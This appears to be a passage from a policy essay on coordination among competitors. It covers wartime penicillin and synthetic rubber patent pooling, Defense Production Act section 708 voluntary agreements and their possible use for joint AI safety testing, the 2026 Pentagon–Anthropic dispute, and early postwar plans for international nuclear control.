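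### Patents and antitrust cases after the war

After the war, the companies stopped sharing their methods and began to build up patents. Penicillin became so cheap that farmers fed it to animals. Pfizer's president, John McKeen, said that making penicillin and streptomycin, an antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis, was a way to "lose your shirt in a hurry." Merck originally held exclusive rights to streptomycin, but the drug's discoverer, Selman Waksman, persuaded the company to let others make it.

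Sampat thinks these low prices led companies to look for drugs they could patent and sell alone. They soon found several "broad-spectrum" antibiotics, which work against more kinds of bacteria than penicillin. American Cyanamid, which owned Lederle, sold Aureomycin, and Pfizer sold Terramycin. Tetracycline, a close relative of both, threatened to bring price competition because other companies might be able to make it.

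Pfizer, Cyanamid and Bristol all claimed to have discovered tetracycline first. Pfizer got the patent and licensed the other two, and Squibb and Upjohn also sold the drug. In *State of North Carolina v. Chas. Pfizer & Co., Inc (1974)*, the state alleged that Pfizer and Cyanamid had misled the Patent Office to get the patent issued, and that Bristol, Squibb and Upjohn had known this when they took their licences. All five companies denied breaking the law.

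Other cases over the same drug had mixed results. The Federal Trade Commission brought charges in 1958, and McKeen replied that Pfizer had never fixed prices or joined a conspiracy (Time's *Government Dissent on Wonder Drugs*). The Commission eventually ordered Pfizer to license tetracycline to other manufacturers, and an appeals court upheld the order in 1968. In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted Pfizer, Cyanamid and Bristol of conspiracy in 1967, but an appeals court overturned the verdict and a judge acquitted them in 1973. The government was still seeking damages from the companies in 1974, according to the Department of Justice's *Amended and Supplemental Complaint*.

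Costello concluded that competition had worked well for penicillin, but that five companies had colluded over the broad-spectrum drugs. He wrote before the acquittal, and used evidence from the Commission's case and Senate hearings. Several of the accused companies had worked together on penicillin during the war, but this does not show that the cooperation taught them to collude. The collapse in penicillin prices had already given them a strong reason to avoid competing on price again.

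## The synthetic rubber programme

The penicillin companies shared ways of making a drug that Oxford had chosen not to patent. Synthetic rubber technology was harder to share because Standard Oil of New Jersey controlled the most important American patents and two of the largest tyre makers were developing their own rubbers.

The United States used 775,000 tons of rubber in 1941, nearly all of it from trees in South-East Asia. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost the whole supply. Field (2023) argues in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* that the shortage hurt American productivity and weakened the armed forces, and adds that many people had seen the risk coming. The best substitute for making tyres was Buna S, which the German chemical company IG Farben had developed in the 1930s. Chemists make it by linking the small molecules butadiene and styrene into long elastic chains.

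### Standard Oil's partnership with IG Farben

Standard Oil, which neither made nor used rubber, acquired its rights to synthetic rubber through a partnership with IG Farben that began with motor fuel, according to *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee by the economist Robert Solo (1959). IG had learned to make petrol from coal, and Standard hoped the same chemistry would help it refine crude oil. In agreements of 1927 and 1929, Standard gave IG about 546,000 of its own shares and received control of the process outside Germany. The companies also agreed not to compete, with Standard keeping to oil and IG to chemicals, except that IG could make oil products from coal in Germany. A joint company would develop ways of making chemicals from oil, with five-eighths of each new process going to the partner that invented it and three-eighths to the other. Standard therefore got a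 minority share in IG's synthetic rubber when IG started making butadiene from oil gases.

The partners did not share equally. Standard gave IG the details of butyl, a rubber Standard's chemists had invented, but in 1940 IG refused to describe its equipment for making Buna rubber. Americans had no rights to IG's processes inside Germany and needed permission even to see the research there. Standard was bargaining as a business, while IG had to consult the Nazi government, and Solo thinks the Germans probably traded commercial benefits for strategic ones. Standard objected when IG considered selling the rubber process to the British and Dutch cartel that controlled natural rubber. The cartel would have bought it only to keep it off the market. In September 1939, after war had broken out, the partners divided their patents in what PSLC, an educational website about polymers, calls the Hague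 Agreement. Standard took the United States and the British and French empires, and IG took the rest of the world.

Thurman Arnold, whose antitrust campaign had also worried the drug companies, took Standard to court over the partnership. The case ended in a consent decree on 25 March 1942. That month Arnold told a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman that the partnership had caused the rubber shortage. He also accused Standard of hiding butyl from the military, although it was cheaper and better than Buna S. Standard's executives denied the accusations.

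The accusation about butyl looks weak in hindsight. When the government asked for 60,000 tons of it in 1943, Standard's process kept failing and produced only 1,373 tons. Standard had also offered the military information about synthetic rubber in January 1939, before anyone in Washington had a plan for making it. But its patents did obstruct other companies. Goodyear had a rubber called Chemigum, and Goodrich had one called Ameripol, which it promoted as "Liberty Rubber" and planned to use in tyres, according to Time. Standard claimed that both were variations on one of its own rubbers, and it was still sending the two companies patent infringement notices in 1941. It also owned an IG method of making butadiene from coal. As an oil company, Standard had no reason to develop that method, and anyone else who tried risked a lawsuit.

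Officials also caused delays. In July 1940 an advisory committee settled on plants for 100,000 tons a year, a figure it reached by adding up what the interested companies offered to build. Jesse Jones, the banker in charge of federal lending, cut this to 40,000 tons in November. The following March he proposed four small plants totalling 10,000 tons, and he returned to 40,000 only after the German victories that spring. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nobody had started building any of the butadiene plants. The partnership with IG probably delayed the United States less than these decisions did, though it left a private company deciding which lines of research Americans could safely pursue.

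Antitrust law may also have contributed to the delay. In January 1940 Standard planned a rubber company that it would own jointly with the tyre makers, keeping 51 per cent. It had already obtained a letter of encouragement from the Army and Navy Munitions Board, partly in the hope that the letter would protect it from legal attack. Three months later it dropped the plan, ostensibly because the company might not survive an antitrust case. Arnold would have had good reason to object to a monopoly run by Standard, but no other plan for a privately developed industry appeared.

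### The agreement of December 1941

On 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard and the four largest tyre makers (Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and United States Rubber) agreed to share their patents and technical information through the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation under Jones. Time gave much of the credit to "nudges from the Department of Justice". Congress did not create the wartime certificate of antitrust immunity until six months later, but the companies had little reason to fear antitrust action for pooling patents at the department's urging.

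The five companies licensed one another's Buna S patents without royalties and set up a committee to exchange technical information. Rubber Reserve could pass that information to any other company that ran a plant for the government, provided that company shared its own in return. In July 1942 the four tyre makers extended the exchange to compounding, the mixing of raw rubber with other ingredients before it goes into a tyre. Sharing patents alone would not have been enough, because many of the best formulas were trade secrets.

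One dispute remained, over IG's American patents, including those for Buna S. The government had seized them as enemy property, but Standard insisted it owned them. In 1943 Standard gave Rubber Reserve a free licence for the life of the patents. Rubber Reserve could then issue permanent free licences to any company that joined the war programme and offered its own patents on similar terms.

The oil and chemical companies that made butadiene and styrene shared much less freely. Rubber Reserve paid a fixed royalty of one-eighth of a cent per pound and left the companies to divide it among themselves. A company that wanted a competitor's technical data first had to know that the data existed, then ask the government's technical adviser, Edward Weidlein, who decided whether the company needed them. Weidlein was also running a research institute in Pittsburgh part-time, and was supposed to arbitrate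 patent disputes between the same companies. Solo thinks the tyre makers' committee worked well enough for its own members, but calls the system for everyone else "utterly inadequate". Weidlein's job was harder than Breit's with the uranium papers, because he had to work out which of many industrial methods would help which factory.

### A standard rubber in government plants

The government called its version of Buna S GR-S, short for Government Rubber-Styrene. All the plants used a common recipe of roughly three parts butadiene to one part styrene. The first plans, in November 1940, would have let each tyre maker produce whatever rubber it liked for its own tyres. With a common rubber, a tyre factory could take supplies from any plant, and a method that worked in one plant was likely to work in the others. Goodrich and Goodyear accepted the standard partly because Standard Oil had pushed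 them towards Buna S, threatening lawsuits over their own rubbers while offering licences for Buna S.

The government paid for and owned the plants, and the companies ran them for their costs plus a fee. As with the Manhattan Project's contractors, a company that helped another plant lost no sales by doing so. But DuPont wanted to leave the atomic business after the war, whereas the rubber companies hoped to buy the plants they were running. Each could choose the equipment for its own plant and fill the plant with processes on which it held patents. That would put it in a strong position to buy the plant later and make the plant less attractive to other buyers.

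The four big tyre makers had the GR-S plants to themselves until the summer of 1942. The government then gave plants of 30,000 tons each to General Tire and to two cooperatives of smaller rubber firms. PSLC gives these figures for GR-S:

| Year | Output in tons |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

Output grew about two-hundredfold in three years, but production started late. The government had called for 450,000 tons of GR-S in 1943, the year it expected to need rubber most, and got about two-fifths of that. Solo considers the programme a failure by its own targets and thinks it avoided serious consequences only by luck, because the Allies put off invading France until 1944. By then there was more synthetic rubber than factories could use, while stocks of natural rubber, which the largest truck and aircraft tyres still needed, were running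 dangerously low.

A standard could also hold back a better product. Chemists knew during the war about "cold rubber", an improved version of GR-S that forms at a lower temperature. The plants did not make it on a large scale because tyre makers did not want to adjust their equipment and methods to a new material mid-war. This made sense if the aim was to make as many tyres as possible by 1944.

### Oil, alcohol and the Baruch Committee

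The main bottleneck was butadiene, which companies could make either from petroleum or from alcohol. In April 1942 the government planned to make nearly all of it from petroleum. Standard and its partners argued that this would be cheaper, which would have been true in peacetime. But their process was untested on a large scale, and it used butylene, a refinery gas that oil companies also needed for aircraft fuel. Alcohol plants were simpler, and similar ones had run for years in Russia and Poland. The government also had a huge surplus of grain from which distillers could make the alcohol.

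Nobody in the government could judge between the two. The engineers who could do so worked for the companies, and Solo found no case in which one of them preferred a competitor's process to his employer's. Jones later told investigators, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." Officials had assumed there was no alcohol to spare. Then a Senate committee led by Guy Gillette, from the farming state of Iowa, began asking questions, and in May 1942 the War Production Board discovered that the country could make 540 million gallons a year, nearly twice its earlier figure. The board raised the planned output of alcohol-based rubber from 40,000 tons to 220,000.

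Congress, still not satisfied, voted in July to create a separate agency to make rubber from farm products. Roosevelt vetoed the bill on 6 August and appointed three men to review the programme: the financier Bernard Baruch, James Conant, who was also helping to run the atomic project, and Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reported within five weeks. They were appalled that an industry costing more than $600 million relied on one part-time technical adviser and on committees drawn from the companies. They also criticised officials for ignoring Russia, which had made synthetic rubber for a decade and had offered its blueprints and experts that February, an offer Weidlein had shelved. An American mission went to Russia in December, but by then the two allies distrusted each other and the main decisions had been made in Washington.

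The committee recommended putting a single director in charge and giving him a technical staff. Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, a railway president. But the committee left the choice of processes almost unchanged because it thought switching would waste more time than it saved. It told the new director to "bull the present program through". Rubber Reserve, the agency the committee had harshly criticised, kept control of building the plants.

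Competition with aircraft fuel became serious and hurt rubber production, although the committee had thought it "need not become serious". Alcohol supplied about 82 per cent of the butadiene in 1943 and 65 per cent in 1944, and the alcohol plants eventually ran at up to twice their planned capacity. The largest rubber plant, at Institute in West Virginia, carried out every step from alcohol to finished rubber on one site, and made 60 per cent of the country's Buna S from alcohol, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting. Solo concludes that nearly all the money spent on petroleum butadiene plants was wasted as far as the war was concerned, but he knew how well the alcohol plants had performed, which nobody could have counted on in 1942. His stronger criticism is that officials handed the choice to companies with a stake in the answer. The farm-state senators who corrected the choice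 also had a stake in it.

### Did sharing weaken innovation?

The most serious criticism of the patent agreements is that they gave companies less reason to improve their methods. Suppose a company made 80 million pounds of butadiene a year with its own processes and kept royalties of one-eighth of a cent a pound, or $100,000. If it adopted a competitor's better process and had to hand over half the royalty, it would lose $50,000. The better process might save $1 million in materials and labour, but the government was repaying those costs and would receive the whole saving, so the company would be better off keeping its worse process.

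A company also gained little by inventing something better itself. The flat royalty covered both past and future inventions, so a company received the same amount whether it transformed the industry or did nothing. Government research contracts had a similar weakness, because they paid for research costs, not results. By 1952 the government had spent about $41 million on them, of which roughly $24 million went to companies and $13 million to universities.

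These incentives were certainly bad, but how much damage they did is harder to show. GR-S itself carried no royalties, so the penalty for adopting a competitor's process applied only to processes for making its ingredients. Several of the main oil companies also licensed some butadiene processes to each other free of charge, which would have reduced the penalty further. Solo argues mostly from the terms of the contracts, and he concedes that companies had other motives and that one hoping to buy the plant it operated might want it to run efficiently. There was no private American tyre-rubber industry at the time to compare with the government's, and during the war the government had frozen the choice of processes for the sake of speed.

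The American Chemical Society takes a more favourable view of the programme. On its plaque in Akron, the centre of the tyre industry, it praises the companies' "unique spirit of technical cooperation" (HMDB, *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945*). A commemorative plaque is unlikely to discuss royalties, but the output figures support the narrower claim that rival companies could build an industry together very quickly.

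Postwar research is a better test of the charge. One of the government's main aims was a synthetic rubber for heavy truck and aircraft tyres, because GR-S overheated in them. In 1954 a joint venture of Goodrich and Gulf Oil announced a synthetic version of natural rubber. The companies had developed it privately after the GR-S exchange ended, as one would expect if sharing had discouraged them. But they relied on a type of catalyst that the German chemist Karl Ziegler had discovered only the year before, so better incentives in the 1940s might not have produced the rubber any sooner.

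### The end of the pool and the sale of the plants

The rubber companies kept running government plants for ten years after the war, whereas the penicillin companies went back to competing as soon as it ended. A committee that reviewed the rubber programme urged the government to sell the plants quickly so that competition could revive research, but there were no buyers at the time. The sharing agreements ended well before the sale. Congress stopped the GR-S exchange in 1946, the styrene agreement ended in 1948, and the butadiene and butyl agreements ended in 1952.

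The companies had pressed for this over Rubber Reserve's objections because they wanted to build up patents and private knowledge before the plants came up for sale. This suggests that they too thought research was worth more when they could keep the results. Rubber Reserve tried to preserve the exchange by paying for research on condition that all the plants could use the results. Some companies did not sign, and those that did could dispute which projects the contracts covered.

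Anyone who bought a GR-S plant could get the older patents free. Nobody outside the companies operating the plants knew how much those companies had discovered since those patents, so a newcomer might buy a plant and then find that its previous operator had a better process ready. The government sold most of the plants in 1955, many of them to their operators.

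## Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress repealed the wartime certificate of antitrust immunity in 1947. In September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, it included a similar power in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Section 708 provides for *voluntary agreements*, in which competitors cooperate under government supervision and gain a defence against antitrust claims. Other sections let the government order companies to accept contracts.

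AI developers might use section 708 to protect a safety agreement. But in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act's compulsory powers against Anthropic because the company had set limits on military use of its AI.

### The steps to an agreement

Under the U.S. Code, the process starts when the president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that the country's defence, or its preparations for defence, may face a direct threat. An official acting for the president must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers, at least ten days before approaching any company. The official, known as the agreement's sponsor, also needs the Attorney General's permission to begin.

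The sponsor then follows the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981), under which FEMA, the federal disaster agency, coordinates the system. The sponsor writes a proposal that names the intended participants and announces each drafting meeting at least seven days ahead. It chairs the meeting, which delegates of both antitrust enforcers attend, and must produce a verbatim transcript. The public can also attend unless the discussion involves classified information, trade secrets or other material that a statute protects.

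The sponsor must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the head of FEMA must approve this certification. The Attorney General must then find in writing that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement, or without one. Congress receives a copy of the agreement.

The agreement is often only a framework, which the participants carry out through *plans of action*, documented methods that need the same certification and finding as the agreement. A federal employee must attend every meeting. The companies must keep all their records of the work, including messages to each other, for five years and let the sponsor, FEMA and the antitrust enforcers inspect them. A single company can give the sponsor information in a private meeting, as long as FEMA and the enforcers promptly get a copy.

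An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The Attorney General or the sponsor can end it at any time, and a company can leave by giving written notice. When an event damages critical infrastructure, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation if the president personally decides that an agreement is necessary.

### What the antitrust defence covers

The antitrust defence does not stop anyone from suing or prosecuting the companies. To use it, a company must prove that its conduct fell within an approved agreement, that it obeyed the rules and the agreement's terms, and that the government actively supervised the work. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

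The Act's antitrust protection is still valuable. The law firm White & Case (2020) notes that it matters most for *per se* violations, which courts condemn outright, because these can lead to criminal charges and large class actions. A joint pause by AI developers could be a *per se* violation.

The defence covers federal antitrust law and similar state laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), the defence probably does not cover state consumer protection laws, which plaintiffs sometimes use to challenge the same conduct.

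### Oil companies in the Iranian and Suez crises

Section 708 originally gave companies much stronger protection, with immunity for anything they did or failed to do at the president's request under an agreement. Oil companies were among the first to benefit.

In 1951 Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, and the world's largest refinery, at Abadan, shut down. Under a voluntary agreement, nineteen American oil companies shared information about supplies and tankers and rerouted oil to countries that had depended on Iran. By 1952 production elsewhere had grown by more than Iran's output before the crisis. The companies had good reason to produce more anyway, since they were taking over a competitor's customers. The agreement therefore probably helped most with moving the oil to where it was needed.

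The participants included five American companies, among them Standard Oil of New Jersey, that the FTC's staff accused in 1952 of running an international cartel with their British and Dutch rivals. The Justice Department sued all five in 1953. Critics could fairly complain that one part of the government was protecting cooperation among companies that another part was trying to break up.

Congress narrowed section 708 in 1955, but the oil agreement predated the change and remained available. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, officials used it to set up the Middle East Emergency Committee, with members from fifteen companies. Britain and France invaded Egypt, and the canal closed in November. President Dwight Eisenhower kept the committee from acting until both countries had agreed to withdraw, so he used the agreement to pressure allies as well as to supply them with oil.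 The companies had made up most of Europe's shortage by the spring.

American companies also raised the price of crude oil in January 1957, and senators accused them of exploiting the emergency. Prosecutors charged 29 companies with fixing prices, but a judge acquitted them in 1960, so the price rise is poor evidence of a conspiracy. The large oil companies controlled the tankers and the wells, so the government needed them but also had reason to distrust them.

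Congress kept changing the law over the following decades, as the notes to the U.S. Code record:

| Year | What Congress changed |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Limited new exemptions to agreements about military equipment that the Defense Department was buying |
| 1969 | Removed that limit |
| 1975 | Replaced immunity with a defence and required a finding of a direct threat |
| 1991 | Put the burden of proof explicitly on the company and required active government supervision |
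| 2009 | Let agreements serve national defence in general, and last five years instead of two |

The most important changes came in 1975. According to a bill summary in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, they involved the Attorney General and the FTC in every aspect of policy and review. Congress also gave oil companies a separate procedure for international emergencies, now in *42 USC 6272*, so they could help carry out an oil-sharing programme that industrial countries had created after the 1973 embargo.

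### Pandemic supplies and nuclear fuel

In 2020 the government used the stricter procedure for medical supplies. On 27 March President Trump authorised voluntary agreements to deal with Covid-19. FEMA published a draft on 19 May and held a public meeting two days later. Under the draft, a senior FEMA executive would chair a committee of officials and companies with expertise in medical supplies. Its members could share information about bottlenecks and future demand, decide which needs were most urgent, and cooperate in making and distributing supplies. The companies would have a defence only for actions that FEMA oversaw and approved.

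The agreement took effect in mid-August, nearly five months after Trump's order. Hospitals had been short of masks and gowns since March, and medical distributors such as McKesson and Cardinal Health were already helping FEMA fly in supplies that spring. They relied on a letter in which the Justice Department quickly assured them that it did not intend to challenge them. The agreement therefore cannot explain the early recovery of supplies, and its later effect is hard to separate from the effects of federal purchases and new factories.

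The Department of Energy is using section 708 to expand domestic nuclear fuel capacity and end reliance on foreign enriched uranium, a problem that will take much longer to solve. Its consortium of American nuclear energy companies covers the whole fuel supply chain, from mining uranium through enrichment to recycling used fuel.

In April 2026 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division approved the updated voluntary agreement and plans of action of the Department of Energy's Defense Production Act consortium (*Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary*). Ted Garrish, the official in charge of nuclear energy, said he was "looking forward to rapid progress" on near-term goals. His remark suggests that the consortium's main achievement so far has been permission to cooperate.

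The next voluntary agreement may cover munitions. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump gave the Defense Secretary the necessary authority in June 2026. The Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy had been working on an agreement since about September 2025.

These programmes are all meant to increase supply or move it where it is needed, and the companies can expect customers for what they produce. None involves a company delaying a product while its competitors also hold back. The record also suggests that section 708 is slow. That is tolerable for building uranium plants but could be a serious problem if developers discovered a dangerous capability a few weeks before a planned release.

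### The Act's expiry dates

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), the Act lapsed after 30 September 2025, and a law passed in November revived it until 30 January 2026. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

Trump signed another stopgap law on 2 September that continues funding and various expiring programmes until 11 December (the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026)). An August draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Defense Production Act's expiry to the same date, so the Act probably now runs until then.

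Section 708 is permanent and survived the 2025 lapse, but the section that defines "national defense" is not exempt from expiration. If the rest of the Act lapsed again, officials could still approve voluntary agreements, though lawyers could dispute what the agreements could cover.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a longer renewal, until September 2031. Its bill would add more about public health to the definition of national defence and let the government give its orders priority only during certain declared emergencies. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

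### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted these terms, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. He said he might invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused.

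The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that Hegseth was probably referring to Title I, the main compulsory part of the Act. Title I lets the government have its orders filled first, which is routine in defence purchasing. It also lets the president allocate companies' goods and services and make them accept contracts, but governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits. President Joe Biden had earlier applied the Act to AI, but only to make developers report on their training and safety tests.

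The main legal doubt was whether the government can force a company to supply something it does not already make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, notes that some agencies believe it can, but he thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Commerce Department's rules normally let companies reject orders for products they do not supply, although the department can direct otherwise.

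The legal question therefore depended largely on whether Claude without Anthropic's restrictions would be a new product. If the Pentagon wanted only to remove the limits from the contract, it could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no other version. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government in that case.

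An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would look much more like a demand for a new product. It might also violate the First Amendment if courts regard training choices as expression. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused one of the FBI's requests, but the FBI relied on a general procedural law, whereas the Defense Production Act gives explicit powers of compulsion.

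Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon used a different power, designating the company a supply-chain risk under a law meant to keep foreign adversaries out of military supply chains. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) recount in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI had built its protections into the technical design and arranged for its staff to work alongside officials, instead of insisting on contractual bans. On 9 March Anthropic sued 18 federal agencies and 17 officials, arguing among other things that the government was punishing it for its speech.

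The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful things the military may do. But it threatened to compel Anthropic's help because the technology was essential to national defence, and then labelled the company a security risk, two positions that were hard to reconcile.

Anthropic was also in a weak position because other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. A common position among developers would have helped, but an agreement among them to refuse a customer's terms is an obvious antitrust risk. Section 708 could have protected such an agreement only if the government had sponsored limits on its own use of AI.

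### Could section 708 cover AI safety standards?

An agreement on safety tests would have to serve national defence, which the Act defines broadly. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) quotes a definition that includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. The president could therefore find that AI models able to break into power grids or hospitals pose a direct threat to national defence.

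Developers could then agree on common tests for this ability, ways to protect their models from theft, and prompt reporting of incidents. Each could privately give its most sensitive results to the sponsor. Government monitoring would provide some verification because officials could inspect the companies' records. But the antitrust enforcers who do much of the monitoring are not experts in testing AI, so the sponsor would need its own technical staff, as the rubber programme did.

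Before 2009, agreements had to help develop preparedness programmes and expand production and supply. Congress replaced this wording with a general reference to national defence, which removes an important objection to an agreement about testing. But FEMA's rules still contain the old wording and void any part of an agreement that conflicts with them. A cautious sponsor would ask FEMA to update its rules first.

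Mehra argues that the Act's purpose is to secure essential goods and that Biden stretched it by using it against speculative AI risks. Yet she accepts that manufacturers can make voluntary agreements to plan for future crises. Her objection is also weaker against tests for a specific ability, such as finding ways into a power company's network, than against tests for broad harms like job losses.

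A more awkward problem is that the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought antitrust law already allowed genuine safety cooperation. If they are right, joint testing may need no voluntary agreement, and an Attorney General who agrees with them would have trouble certifying one.

### The obstacles to pacing

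Pacing needs the protection more, because a pause restricts output. The most defensible pause would be short and specific. If a model passed an agreed threshold in hacking tests, its developer would delay the release while the government warned infrastructure operators and the operators repaired the weaknesses. This would protect critical infrastructure fairly directly, and no developer would lose its place to a rival that had skipped the wait.

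An open-ended slowdown would be much harder to justify. The president would have to find that slower AI development helps national defence, but Trump has argued that the country must stay ahead of China. The rest of the Act is largely about getting more of what the military needs, and a court would probably notice that a slowdown doesn't fit that purpose.

Even a short delay in releasing a model would raise the question of whether the defence covers omissions. The 1942 certificate covered omissions as well as acts, and so did section 708 until 1991. Since then, the section has covered "any action taken to develop or carry out" an agreement. A plaintiff could argue that not releasing a model is an unprotected omission. The companies would reply that a decision to delay is an action, and that another part of the section still refers to omissions when describing how the protection ends. FEMA's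 2020 draft also included omissions in the protection. The companies have the better argument, since any agreement to coordinate production includes some things the companies agree not to do, but relying on it would be risky because the point is untested.

A voluntary agreement also does little to restrain a company that wants to leave, because the company can do so by giving notice. In the earlier example of two developers, the agreement therefore adds no penalty for skipping a test, and joint testing is stable only if a developer that skips alone would already do worse than if it tested. The government might impose a penalty separately, for example by refusing to buy from developers who leave, but section 708 provides none. If a developer breaks a contract with a customer mainly because of something it did under the agreement during an emergency, section 708 does give it a defence.

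Foreign competition law could be an obstacle even if every developer stayed in the agreement. Section 708 has no effect on European or British competition law, and delaying a worldwide release would affect customers in both places. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Companies sometimes defend themselves by showing that a government forced them to act, but this would be difficult when the agreement is voluntary. The American government would probably need European regulators to agree before the delay began, which would take still more time.

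Finally, developers would depend on a sponsor whose aims might change. Eisenhower held back the oil committee for diplomatic reasons, and a future administration could end a pacing agreement whenever it wanted more powerful models. Developers would then lose protection for any further coordination. The choice of department also matters. The Pentagon has the clearest connection to national defence, but Anthropic would have little reason to trust it to supervise safety limits. An agency more committed to safety might struggle to persuade the president to approve the limits.

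## Nuclear control and weapon safety between the United States and its rivals

A government supervises companies that join a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, but no higher authority supervised the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945. In 1946 the two countries discussed a plan to hand all dangerous atomic work to an international authority, but it had effectively failed by the end of the year. From the 1960s, American officials tried the much smaller step of helping rivals keep control of the weapons they already had. They had some success with the Soviet Union and later with Russia, but less with China.

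### An authority to own the mines and plants

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency in Tennessee. The others included Oppenheimer, a Monsanto executive and a General Electric executive. Historians usually call the group's plan the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

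Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, considered and unanimously rejected a system in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Uranium goes through most of the same steps whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb, so an inspector who finds an enrichment plant learns little about what its owner intends. The group cited an estimate that a single gas diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and good engineers would not want such a dreary job. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Finally, a country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

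The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and run the plants that made bomb material. A country that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would only have to find the mine. As in the earlier example of two developers, penalties deter only if detection is likely enough. The plan was meant to make detection more likely by making violations easier to recognise.

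This was possible because atomic energy depended on uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process. The authority would also do its own research, which would keep its staff up to date and attract better people than policing would.

Under the plan, the United States would release its secrets in stages: first enough information for other countries to judge the plan, then most of the remaining science, then industrial methods, and finally the design of the bomb. Acheson's committee, which included Vannevar Bush, James Conant and General Groves, thought the first release might save a capable country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants also wanted the United States to be relatively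 secure if the plan collapsed halfway. This was a sensible precaution for the United States, but the plan gave countries without the bomb no similar protection.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had reviewed the rubber programme in 1942, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch began his speech on 14 June by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

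Baruch kept the international authority but disliked how the consultants dealt with violations. They had wanted early, unmistakable warnings that would give other countries time to respond. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this as relying on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch wanted fixed penalties for offences such as making a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He also wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto over these penalties, because otherwise a great power could block its own punishment. Acheson thought the change would achieve little, since nobody could punish the Soviet Union without a war.

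Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, made a proposal that reversed the American order.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| Response to a violation | Early warning, then action by other countries | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws; the veto stays |
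| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, with no date | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Gromyko left the details of international control for later talks. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it alone would have given up weapons at the start.

Events outside the talks did not help. On 1 July the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and a month later Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which kept American nuclear secrets even from Britain. On 30 December ten of the UN commission's 12 members voted for a report that endorsed the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A majority was not enough, because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested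 its own bomb in August 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Three explanations of the failure

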